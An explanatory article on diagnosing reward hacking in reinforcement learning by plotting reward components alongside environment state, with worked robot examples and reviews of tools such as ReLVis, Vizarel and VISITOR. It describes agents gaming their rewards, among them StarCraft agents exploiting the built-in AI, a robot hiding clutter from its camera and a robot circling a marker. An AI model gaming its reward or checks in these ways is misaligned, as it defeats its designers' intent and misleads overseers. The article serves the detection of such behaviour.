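# Plotting Reward Alongside Environment State to Diagnose Reward Hacking

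## Reward functions, reward hacking and reward traces

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes actions, a program scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its scores. The method has produced superhuman players of board and video games, robot controllers, and language models that write code and do mathematics. Its best-known weakness is the score, which is only an attempt to express a goal in numbers. Agents quite often learn behaviour that scores well but does little or nothing to achieve the goal.

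Plotting reward alongside environment state is a technique for finding reward hacking. An engineer plots the reward over time next to a picture or record of what the agent was doing at each moment, then checks whether the agent was rewarded for the behaviour the designers intended.

### The basic terms, through a cleaning robot

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The state is the situation at a given instant, including where the robot stands, how its arm is bent, where the mug is and whether the mug is intact. An action is whatever the robot does next, such as turning a wheel or closing its gripper. After each action, the reward function, which is code that the designers write, returns a number called the reward. The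 reward might be positive when the mug gets nearer the sink and negative when the mug breaks.

An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the mug is in the sink, the mug breaks, or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to increase the average return.

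Many algorithms also make later rewards count for less. In the notation of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which is standard, the expected return of a policy π under a reward function r is

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, E is an average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The goal enters this formula only through r, so training cannot recover any part of the goal that r omits.

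### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

No program can compute "keep the house the way its owner likes it", so designers train on a substitute that a program can compute, called the proxy reward. The goal they want the agent to achieve is the intended objective. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why a substitute is often unavoidable. Some goals, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, are too hard to specify. Others are easy to specify but achieved too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A win is easy to detect, but a beginner agent never gets one, so a reward for winning alone teaches it nothing. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents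 learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose for that reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an early and influential account, describing an easy solution that maximises the written objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, an office robot that earns reward when it finds no mess might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

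Researchers have since tried to make the idea exact. Write R for the reward in training and R* for the intended one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* counts a change of policy from π to π′ as reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

In words, the change looks like progress on the proxy and makes the real performance worse.

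*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and shows that almost no such proxies exist. If the agent may adopt any policy, including those that choose partly at random, then a proxy that doesn't rank every policy just as the true reward does is unhackable only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and so useless for training. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with the rewards as weights. Two such sums with different weights leave room to shift the visits so that one rises while the other falls. The result guarantees only that a harmful change of policy exists, so whether a particular training run has found one must be checked empirically.

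*Correlated Proxies* (2024) helps explain why reward hacking tends to appear late in training. It defines a proxy relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy tracks the true reward while the agent behaves roughly like the base policy, but may differ from it by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. A proxy can therefore pass every check on ordinary behaviour and still fail once training leads the agent into unusual situations.

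Neither formal definition fits every case that people would call a hack. If the intended objective in NetHack is only to win, the agents' true performance was practically zero both before and after training, so it did not fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) acknowledges that its own test, a rising proxy with falling task performance, can miss exploits that are present from the beginning or that raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. The looser wording covers these cases too, and it is closer to what a person judges when watching a replay.

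### What the usual training chart leaves out

The standard plot of a training run shows average return against training time. Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *ReLVis*, call this measure "not a robust indicator" of whether the agent has learned what the analyst needs. It is unreliable because the chart shows return under R but not under R*, and return under R rises when a policy exploits the proxy.

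Suppose, for example, that the designers reward the cleaning robot for reducing visible clutter. Ten objects lie on the floor, and the robot gets one point whenever an object disappears from its camera's view. One policy carries each object to its proper place, scoring a point every 30 steps and finishing at step 300. Another shoves everything under the sofa, scoring a point every 6 steps and finishing at step 60. Without discounting, both policies have a return of ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, tidying returns about 2.7 and hiding about 7.3. If training moved the robot from tidying to hiding, the chart would show a steep climb that looked healthy.

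Jakob Foerster described one such climb to Dharna and colleagues. In early experiments, teams of agents were learning to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was on course until they looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle fairly well for them.

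The obvious remedy is to measure the real goal separately. In a worked example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bista imagines a learned controller that splits a company's network traffic between two kinds of link. Compared with the old rule-based controller, it raises reward from 14.2 to 18.7, but it also raises 95th-percentile delay from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds, past the agreed limit, and doubles packet loss from 0.8% to 1.6%. A safer, retrained version brings the delay down to 18.7 milliseconds but earns a reward of only 16.4, so choosing by reward alone would select the worst of the three controllers.

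*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* likewise recommends reporting the proxy score and the independently assessed performance separately. This is good advice wherever a second measure exists, but someone has to think of that measure in advance. The StarCraft team would have had to suspect that agents might leave the battlefield before it could count how often they did. A second number also shows only that something is wrong, not what the agent is doing.

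Saldanha and colleagues also point out that when a team tries several reward functions, the returns from different runs are not comparable, so the team cannot even use the chart to rank the candidates.

### Reward traces and state views

A reward trace records the reward at every step of an episode. It preserves the order of events, which is lost when the rewards are summed into a return. Many reward functions add several terms, called reward components, such as speed, energy use and contact with the ground. Each component can have its own trace. A state view displays the environment at a chosen step. For a robot, it may be a rendered image or a plot of joint angles; for a language model, it is a passage of the transcript.

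For the cleaning robot, the reward trace of the hiding policy has ten spikes, all within the first 60 steps. This is odd but hardly proof of reward hacking, since a very fast robot that cleaned properly would also get its points close together. The image at step 6 shows a sock going under the sofa, which might be an accident, because robots are clumsy. But the point arrives at the instant the sock vanishes, and the same thing happens nine more times. Together, the trace and the images show the engineer which behaviour was rewarded and when, and therefore what further training will strengthen.

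The display still does not show the intended objective. Viewers have to know it already, and someone who did not know that socks belong in drawers would think the robot was doing well.

Bista recommends looking at the episodes with high reward. An exploit is most likely to be among these apparent successes, although people who debug software usually start with the failures.

The idea took shape around 2019, when *ReLVis*, a paper presenting a visual tool for following training experiments, gave reward hacking as a reason to examine behaviour as well as total reward. In *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) presented a tool called Vizarel and proposed plotting the separate components of the reward against the states. They thought this could help designers write rewards "immune to reward hacking". Neither paper's worked examples show its tool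 exposing a reward hack.

### Three faults that can look alike

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward curve levels off well below the maximum. The reward function may be wrong. For example, the penalty for battery use may be so large that fetching objects from the far room lowers the total reward, so leaving them there is the best available policy. Or the policy may be badly trained, so that fetching the objects would raise the total reward but the robot never found a way to do it. Or the simulator may have a bug, such as a sock that has sunk into the floor where no gripper could lift it. All three problems can produce the same curve, but each needs a different fix.

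Asking what perfect learning would do helps distinguish a wrong reward from poor training. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. When the objective is correct, harmful results come from poor or insufficient training data, or from a model too limited for the task. Better training therefore fixes a badly trained policy but tends to worsen the behavior that a wrong reward produces.

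An engineer can check whether the reward function or the training is at fault by writing a simple script that does the job properly and comparing its return with that of the learned policy. If the script fetches everything and earns less than the robot that stays put, the reward function ranks the wrong behaviour higher. If the script earns more, training failed to find the better behaviour. In that case, Bista suggests checking whether an agent acting at random ever receives a positive reward. If it never does, the learning algorithm has had no positive reward to learn from.

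Replays also help here. Saldanha and colleagues watched a simulated two-legged walker learn a successful gait and then lose it, and failed attempts were still common late in training. The behaviour changed so quickly that they suspected the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the policy, was too high, and nothing in the pattern suggested a problem with the reward.

An agent in training may well find a simulator bug before a person does. Bista advises checking for such bugs before training anything, by running crude policies that act at random, do nothing, take whatever gives immediate reward, or are deliberately bad. If any of them produces impossible results, the environment is at fault. Bista lists mundane bugs: packet counters that carry over from one episode to the next, a simulator that moves everything twice per step, and one that credits a network with the traffic users offered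 instead of the traffic that arrived.

The categories overlap. *muPRL* (2024) builds a taxonomy of real faults in reinforcement-learning programs and separates faults in the reward function from faults in the training process. But one of its reward faults is needless normalisation, or rescaling, of the reward, which harms training. On a chart, this fault would look like a badly trained policy, and it involves no reward hacking.

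A wrong reward is also hard to separate from a faulty simulator. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task, and they count exploiting either as reward hacking. They classify cases largely by how the problem was fixed. The StarCraft researchers changed the simulator so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in, so the case counts as an environment fault. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving the battlefield, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

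## Recording and plotting the components of a reward

Training code has to compute the separate components of a reward before it can add them up, so saving them along with their sum costs very little. In symbols, the reward at step t is

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i \, f_i(s_t, a_t)$$

Each function f_i measures one thing about the state and action, such as the robot's speed or the forces in its joints. The weight w_i sets how much this measurement counts, and a negative weight makes the component a penalty. A component that measures a change, such as distance gained, also needs the state after the action. Since the return is a sum of rewards, and each reward is a sum of components, the return splits exactly into one subtotal per component. An engineer can look up how many of an episode's points came from each component.

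The weights on a reward's components can differ by orders of magnitude. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for mjlab, an open-source robot-training framework, gives an example with a weight of 1 on staying alive and −0.0001 on the sum of squared joint forces. If that sum is 5,000, the penalty is 0.5.

### A robot that keeps returning to a marker

Suppose a wheeled robot starts 10 m from a goal and moves 0.25 m per step. It earns 1 point per metre of net progress towards the goal and 2 points for every touch of a checkpoint marker. It loses 0.1 points per step. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. The designers placed three markers along the route, at 2, 5 and 8 m, to draw the robot towards the goal.

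In the intended run, the robot drives straight to the goal in 40 steps and touches each marker once. Its return is 10 + 6 − 4 + 20 = 32.

Another policy drives to the first marker, touches it at step 8, continues for half a metre, then comes back and touches it again at step 12. It repeats this four-step loop until time runs out, touching the marker 24 times in total. Its return is 2 + 48 − 10 = 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, the looping run still has the higher return, 25.0 compared with 23.5.

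| Component | Intended run | Looping run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Markers | 6 | 48 | +42 |
| Steps | −4 | −10 | −6 |
| Goal | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Return | 32 | 40 | +8 |

In the intended run, progress is a flat line at +0.25 and the step cost is a flat line at −0.1. The marker trace is zero except for spikes of 2 at steps 8, 20 and 32. The goal trace is zero until a spike of 20 at step 40. Position plotted against time is a straight line from 0 to 10 m.

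In the looping run, the goal trace never leaves zero, and the step cost is the same flat line as before, only longer. The marker trace looks like a comb, with a tooth at every fourth step from 8 to 100. Progress starts at +0.25, but from step 11 it alternates between two steps at −0.25 and two at +0.25. The position plot climbs to 2 m and then zigzags between 2 and 2.5 m for the rest of the episode. One lap looks like this:

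| Step | Position (m) | Progress | Marker | Step cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00 | +0.25 | +2 | −0.1 | +2.15 |
| 9 | 2.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| 10 | 2.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| 11 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.35 |
| 12 | 2.00 | −0.25 | +2 | −0.1 | +1.65 |

Either plot alone would be ambiguous. The regular spikes could come from a long course with 24 markers, and the zigzag could come from a badly trained robot that had got lost. Together, the plots show that every spike occurs when the robot returns to the same marker. The subtotals are consistent with this, since the marker term is the only one that favours the looping run. Without it, the intended run would earn 26 and the looping run −8.

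The marker term correctly records that the robot touches the marker 24 times. Its fault is that it adds reward for every touch, when the designers only cared about the first.

This robot could earn a higher return than it gets from looping alone by circling the first marker until step 68 and then driving to the goal, arriving at step 100. It would touch the first marker 16 times and the other two once each, for a return of 10 + 36 − 10 + 20 = 56. It would also complete the task and collect the goal bonus, so a chart of success rates would look perfect, and raising the bonus wouldn't discourage the circling. But the marker component would be 36, when the designers expected at most 6. Such expected limits are worth writing down before training, when nobody has a good-looking result to defend.

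### Choices that change the picture

An engineer can draw the same record in quite different ways, and some of them would make the marker loop hard to see.

A plot can show either raw values, f_i, or weighted values, w_i f_i. Raw values keep their natural units. In one lap the robot uses four steps and makes one touch, so a raw plot makes time look like the larger component. In points, the lap earns 2 for the touch and loses only 0.4 for the time. Training responds to points, so weighted values are better for finding out what drives the behaviour. They are worse for comparing runs with different weights, because if the designers halve the marker weight, the weighted trace halves even when the robot behaves the same. Saving the raw values and the weights allows both plots, because an engineer can multiply them later.

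Each component can be plotted per step or as a running total. A per-step trace shows exactly when each reward is given, so it works well alongside a replay, but small, steady penalties are hard to see in it. They are easier to see in a cumulative trace. There, the step penalty becomes a slope that ends at −10, while the marker reward becomes a staircase that ends at 48. However, a brief, odd reward in a component that gives rewards often makes only a slight kink in a cumulative line. A reinforcement-learning add-on for the machine-learning library PyTorch keeps these running totals, separately for several rewards if the user wants.

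The remaining reward, the sum from a given step to the end of the episode, is useful for comparing decisions. After step 8, the two robots are at the same marker and have each earned 3.2 points. The one that drives on earns another 28.8 points, and the one that turns back earns another 36.8. The reward function is faulty because it gives more reward for circling from that marker than for going on to the goal. But the remaining reward depends on everything that happened later, so a high value at one step doesn't necessarily mean that anything good happened there. It is also calculated from the finished record, unlike the agent's own predictions of future reward.

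Plotting all components on a common vertical scale makes their heights comparable, but one large term can flatten the others. If a chart 10 cm tall has to fit the goal bonus of 20, the step penalty lies half a millimetre below zero. Separate scales make every shape visible, but they also make a trivial penalty look as important as the goal bonus. A reasonable compromise is to draw the cumulative traces on a common scale, to see which terms matter, and the per-step traces on separate scales, to see when each term contributes.

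The last choice is whether to plot one episode or an average over thousands. Only a single episode keeps the order of events, but that episode may be unusual. An average is steadier and shows how common a behaviour is becoming. Suppose one episode in ten becomes a looping run and the rest go as intended. The mean return rises from 32 to 32.8, which would probably look like noise, while the mean marker reward rises from 6 to 10.2, which is much easier to notice. Averaged components can therefore give an earlier warning than the averaged return.

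If many robots circle out of step with one another, averaging their reward traces at each moment hides the laps, because the regular spikes blur into a level line at 0.5 points per step. The average marker reward of 10.2 doesn't describe a typical episode either, since no single episode has that value. Averages over finished episodes also give more weight to robots with short episodes. A robot that needs 40 steps per attempt finishes five episodes in the time a looping robot finishes two, so looping robots make up a larger share of the simulated robots than of the episodes in the log.

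### Why progress cannot pay for a loop

The progress and marker terms are both forms of reward shaping, which guides the robot before it has ever found the goal. The looping robot can exploit only the marker term. It loses on the way back whatever progress reward it gained on the way out, so a full loop earns no net progress reward, whatever route it takes.

In the mathematics, the height of the hill becomes a potential, Φ, a function that gives every state a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, set out the standard definition of potential-based shaping, which adds this amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

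$$F(s, s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance left to the goal, and leave out discounting for now by setting γ to 1. Moving from 9 m away to 8.75 m away then earns −8.75 − (−9) = 0.25, which is exactly what the progress term pays. Over an episode of n steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

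Each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. On a lap that ends where it began, these two are equal and cancel, so the sum is zero. The marker term adds 2 points on every lap, so no choice of potential could produce it.

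Any component can therefore be tested quickly by adding it up over a stretch of the episode in which the agent returns to the same state. A positive sum means that the component rewards going in circles, which may be fine for, say, a robot that patrols a building. The step penalty also has a nonzero sum, but this is harmless because the sum is negative, so the penalty discourages loops.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle and got rewards for heading towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the rewards repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that did not come from a potential. It showed that a designer can add a difference of potentials to the reward, using any potential, without changing which policy is best.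 It also showed that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Ng and colleagues also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, the two kinds of hint in the robot example. A subgoal potential for the markers could be −2 for every marker still ahead of the robot. The robot would gain 2 points for passing a marker forwards and lose 2 for going back behind it. The intended run would still earn 32, but the looping run would drop to 2 + 2 − 10 = −6. Rewarding only the first touch of each marker would give the same totals, but the state would need to record which markers the robot had touched.

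Robot training often breaks one of the guarantee's conditions. The shaping rewards cancel except for the potentials at the start and end of the episode, so their total depends on where the episode stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the common practice of limiting episode length can change the best policy, because an episode may stop at any potential. The known remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In the marker example, the goal already has a potential of zero, but the looping robot runs out of time at a potential of −8. Setting this to zero would add 8 points at the last step, raising the robot's return from 40 to 48.

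Shaping of this kind is supposed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the correct version can't offset a fault in another term. The original progress term slightly offset the fault by giving the intended run 8 points more than the looping run, which is why the hack scores better under the correct version. Some designers deliberately accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, which leaves the final potentials in place.

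Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of behaviours only when those behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. A robot that starts 4 m from the goal can collect at most 4 points for progress, so a lower progress subtotal might only mean that the robot started closer. The potential must also stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers a potential that does not vary with time, whereas many current methods revise their shaping rewards during training.

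Discounting can make the shaping component easy to misread in a plot. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stands still at the start receives 0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = +0.1 from shaping at every step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 10 points, as much as the plain progress term gives for reaching the goal. Shaping still doesn't favor idleness, because in an endless episode it adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the discounted return of every policy that starts from s₀. The logged subtotal is misleading because it adds up the steps without discounting them.

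### What robot-training software records

Current robot-training frameworks routinely record reward components. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's open-source framework, does this with a reward manager. The reference page *omni.isaac.lab.managers* describes how the manager computes each weighted term at every step, adds the terms up, and keeps a separate running total for each. When an episode ends, the manager returns these totals for logging.

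mjlab, which works in much the same way, labels each total "Episode_Reward" followed by the name of the term. The logs go to TensorBoard, a dashboard that draws charts in a web browser, or to Weights & Biases, a commercial service with a similar purpose. Each component gets its own curve, with training time along the bottom. In the marker example, an engineer would see the marker curve climb far past 6 while the goal curve sank to zero. That would be enough to suspect the marker term, but not to see the robot going back and forth. Some systems also pass such component statistics to a language model, which then suggests changes to the reward.

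These logs often record reward terms after scaling. Both frameworks multiply each term by the duration of a step, which, according to the mjlab documentation, gives a task the same expected return at 50 steps per second as at 200. This works for rewards that continue over time, such as a reward for speed, but not for a reward that arrives in a single step. A 2-point marker touch would become 0.04 points at 50 steps per second and 0.01 at 200. Changing the step rate can therefore alter the balance between the terms even if the weights stay the same.

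mjlab also divides each component's total by the duration of the episode, to make runs of different lengths comparable. If this means the time that each episode actually lasted, the effect on the marker example is startling. The intended run earns 32 points in 40 steps, or 0.80 per step, and the looping run earns 40 points in 100 steps, or 0.40 per step. As the hack took over, the return would rise while the logged rates, added together, fell by half. The marker rate would still stand out, rising from 0.15 to 0.48. The step cost would stay at −0.1 throughout and give no hint that episodes were getting longer. Dividing by the 100-step limit instead would give 0.32 and 0.40 and keep the two runs in the right order, so it is worth checking in the code which duration it uses.

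Sometimes the components do not add up to the reward the agent received. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to a framework for training legged robots, includes an option to clip the total. If the marker robot's software replaced every negative total with zero, the one losing step in each lap would score zero, and the looping run would earn 48.05 points, although its components would still add up to 40. Plotting the difference between the reward received and the sum of the components would show this discrepancy.

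Designers often want to watch a quantity without rewarding it. In Isaac Lab, they can't do this by setting a reward term's weight to zero, because the program ignores such terms, according to *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*. mjlab's *Metrics* describes a separate facility that logs quantities such as tracking error, contact force or energy use next to the reward curves, with no effect on training. It can report either the average over an episode or the value at the last step. The last-step value suits yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot is still standing. For the marker robot, a good choice would be the final distance to the goal, which would be 0 m for the intended run and 8 m for the looping one.

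All of these logs summarise whole episodes. To see components change within an episode, Isaac Lab users can turn on live plots. The developers added these in December 2024 through pull request 893, which let the reward manager and the other managers send each term's current value to an on-screen chart. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env* shows that the charting tool is still part of the program in 2026.

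An engineer who notices a strange spike in a live plot will usually want to go back to it after it has scrolled out of view. Isaac Lab's *Visualization* lists four viewers, and one of them, Rerun, can save a recording and let the user drag a slider through time. Engineers have to plan ahead, because the settings that keep past positions and plot values are off by default. Rerun may also slow down or crash with many simulated robots, so a practical routine is to train without a display and then replay a saved checkpoint with only a few robots. Isaac Lab's *Reinforcement Learning Workflows* gives separate commands for the two stages.

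When a user limits how many robots a viewer displays, Isaac Lab picks them at random unless the user specifies which ones to show. Random selection is sensible for judging typical behaviour but poor for finding a rare hack. If one robot in a hundred is circling a marker, a random sample of 16 will miss every circling robot about 85% of the time. Showing the robots with the highest marker reward would reveal one immediately.

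Isaac Lab's built-in live plots work only in the Kit viewer, which is built into NVIDIA's own simulator, while its time slider is in another viewer, Rerun. It seems possible to have both plots and the slider in Rerun. Isaac Lab starts Rerun through the viewer code of Newton, a physics engine, and this code has a function that sends any number to Rerun as a time-series plot. An engineer could call this function once per reward component at every step to get the reward traces and the moving robot in the same recording.

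## Linking the reward plot to what the agent was doing

An engineer who sees a strange spike in a reward plot wants to know what the agent was doing at that moment. If the plot and video are separate, the engineer has to read the step number off the plot and find the same moment in the video, which works only if their timestamps agree. With linked views, selecting a point in one display automatically shows the matching point in the others.

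### Building a linked display

The program first has to save the state, the action and each reward component at every step, indexed by episode and step number. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes the first version of a tool that does this with only two extra lines of training code, one to start the logger and one to pass it the data. A separate thread writes the data to disk so that logging slows training less. Designers often revise the reward function between runs, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends saving the version of the reward code with each record.

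The display then plots reward against step number and, next to the plot, renders the state at one selected step. All the panels read the selected step from a shared variable. Clicking on the plot or moving a slider under the image changes this variable and redraws every panel, so the link works in both directions.

Being able to select many steps at once also helps. Take the marker robot from the previous section, which earned 2 points for every touch of a marker and learned to go back and forth over the first one. Selecting all the marker spikes in the looping run highlights 24 steps on the position plot, all at 2 m. Selecting every position between 2 and 2.5 m on the position plot highlights 93 of the 100 steps on the reward plot, including all the marker spikes. In the intended run, the same selection highlights 3 of the 40 steps.

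An action produces both a reward and a new state, and programs differ in whether they record that reward under the old step or the new one. If the display mixes the two conventions, every picture is one step early or late relative to its reward. For the looping robot, every touch would then appear with the robot a quarter of a metre from the marker, and an engineer might wrongly suspect a bug in the touch sensor.

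The plot can also mislead at the end of an episode, because many frameworks restart a finished robot automatically. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which each step computes the reward, resets any finished robot, and then produces the next observation. The observation returned with the last reward therefore belongs to the next episode. In the intended run, the 20-point spike for reaching the goal would appear beside a robot standing at the start. According to mjlab's *Changelog*, a version released in April 2026 lets users turn off the automatic reset, although this suits custom training programs and not the one that comes with mjlab. The same version has a recorder that can save data just before a reset.

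Some events also happen between saved states. A simulator usually computes the physics several times per action, so a robot's shin can hit a stair and bounce off before the next saved state. mjlab now keeps a short history of contact forces, which lets the reward function detect these collisions. The reward trace can then show a correct penalty at a step where the saved state shows no contact.

### The picture and the numbers the agent receives

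In a task where an agent has to balance a pendulum upright, the agent receives three numbers: the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and its speed of rotation. Deshpande and Schneider's tool plots each number over time and also renders the pendulum as an image. People understand the image faster, especially for something like a robot arm with many joints. But the agent never sees the image, and a still image doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving.

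Showing both the agent's observation and the full environment state is particularly useful for diagnosing reward hacking, because a hack may depend on the difference between them. At the end of an episode, the cleaning robot's camera shows a clear floor whether the robot tidied the socks away or pushed them under the sofa, so the two policies look equally good from the camera image alone. A view of the whole room alone shows where the socks went, but not that they had left the camera's view, which earned the robot its points.

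A reward function may also use quantities that the agent doesn't receive, such as an object's exact position in the simulator, so these are worth plotting too. As Zakka and colleagues describe, mjlab can clip the agent's observations, add noise to them and delay them by several steps. An action that looks senseless given the current state may have been reasonable given the delayed observations.

The viewer's picture can be wrong. mjlab's *Viewers* warns that its browser-based viewer fixes the colours and sizes of objects when it builds the scene. If the training program varies these at random between simulations, as is common, the viewer keeps showing the originals. Until April 2026, mjlab also drew incorrect contact forces for some types of motor, because the viewer recalculated the forces as if the motors were off. Saving the values that the reward function used is safer than recomputing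 them for the display.

### ReLVis and Vizarel

Saldanha and colleagues built ReLVis in 2019 for people with too many episodes to watch. Their experiments with a two-legged walker alone produced 15,943. ReLVis draws each episode as a small thumbnail called a squiggle. It uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce the agent's observations at each step to two numbers, which are the combinations of measurements that vary the most. It then plots each pair of numbers as a point and draws a line through the points. For repetitive motion such as walking, ReLVis draws only one cycle from the middle of the episode.

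One of its displays plots the squiggles with training time on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, so an engineer can see which shapes of behaviour earned which scores. Selecting a squiggle opens that episode's reward curve beside a video of the agent. In the pendulum task, Saldanha and colleagues found three successful strategies this way: swinging up in one go, swinging up in two, and holding the pendulum at the top when it started there. The squiggles grouped similar episodes together, but the researchers needed the video to see what the agent was doing in each group.

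They also compared two reward functions for a car that has to climb a steep hill. The engine is too weak for the car to go straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. One reward function was sparse, giving reward only for reaching the goal. The other gave reward equal to the car's elevation. The two returns are in different units, so the researchers compared plots of the car's position and the force it applied. With the sparse reward, the car learned to push backwards at full force and use the opposite slope. With the elevation reward, it mostly pushed forwards.

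This is the nearest ReLVis came to exposing a faulty reward. The elevation reward has a weakness, since it is given for height at every step and not for gains in height, so a car that sits halfway up a slope keeps collecting it. But Saldanha and colleagues did not report which behaviour received more elevation reward in total. The wrong behaviour may have received more, or the car may never have found the better one.

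Vizarel, which followed in 2020, has separate panels for the state, the action and the reward, with one plot per reward component where available. In the first version, users had to click on a step to update the picture, but by August 2020 they only had to point at it.

Vizarel also has a panel for the replay buffer, a store of past steps that some algorithms learn from repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The panel plots the entries as points on a two-dimensional map, with similar entries close together. The user can draw a loop around a group of points to see the range of actions or rewards in it, or select one point to retrieve the episode it came from.

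The size of each point depends on its temporal-difference error, which measures how wrong the agent's prediction of future reward was. If V(s) is the reward the agent expects to collect from state s onwards, the error at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms are the reward received plus the discounted prediction from the next state. The last term is the agent's prediction from one step earlier.

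Deshpande and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated running robot. They took the wide variation in the errors as a sign that the agent was overestimating its future reward, and they recommended algorithms that reduce this problem. Overestimation is a fault in training, not a reward hack, even though the same paper proposed component plots as a defence against hacking. Large errors are also a poor guide to an established hack. A robot that has circled the same marker thousands of times can accurately predict what the next lap will earn. Its errors are close to zero, so its points on the map are small, and the display draws the engineer's attention elsewhere.

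In December, Deshpande (2020) made a more modest claim about hacking, writing in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that combining the panels "could help alert researchers to reward hacking". The thesis also gives preliminary results from a survey of people who use reinforcement learning. On average, they rated Vizarel 7.5 out of 10 for helping them find bugs, 7.0 for finding improvements and 8.0 for checking whether an algorithm was working as intended. Respondents thought it might show the effects of changing the weights in a reward function, and asked for a way to search and filter the replay buffer. These are opinions about how useful the tool would be, since nobody in the survey had to use it to find a fault. Deshpande left a comparison with existing tools for later work.

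The thesis also shows that linking takes little computing time. For the running robot, it took two minutes to run the episodes, 45 seconds to build the panels and five seconds to load them.

### VISITOR's map of states

Before building *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed reinforcement-learning experts about how they worked. The experts relied on summary statistics and videos, and none regularly used tools that highlight which inputs affected a decision. VISITOR therefore combines a map of states with two things the experts already knew, a reward chart and a picture of the environment.

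The reward chart can switch between reward per step, running total and remaining reward. A second curve can show any quantity the environment reports at each step, so an engineer could use it to plot one component of the reward. A slider under the chart moves through time. Selecting a range of reward values highlights the matching states on the map.

The map uses an algorithm called UMAP, which places each state on a flat surface so that similar states tend to be close together. All episodes appear on the same map, so the user can compare them, and lines join each state to the next. The user can colour the states by reward, action or predicted future reward. When zoomed out, the map shows only how densely states fill each area, and pictures of individual states appear when the user zooms in. The software also suggests clusters of states for the user to label.

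Repetitive behaviour should be easy to recognise on a map like this. The looping marker robot would repeatedly trace the same small ring, and colouring the states by reward would highlight one spot on it. For a robot that drives around a floor, a simple floor plan may be even better, and VISITOR accepts real coordinates in place of the computed ones.

Such a map has a weakness: it depends on how similarity is measured. If the states are images, a room with the sock in a drawer and the same room with the sock under the sofa may appear at almost the same point, because the sock covers very few pixels, even though its location is what matters. The map also shows only states that some agent has visited.

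### What eight experts found with VISITOR

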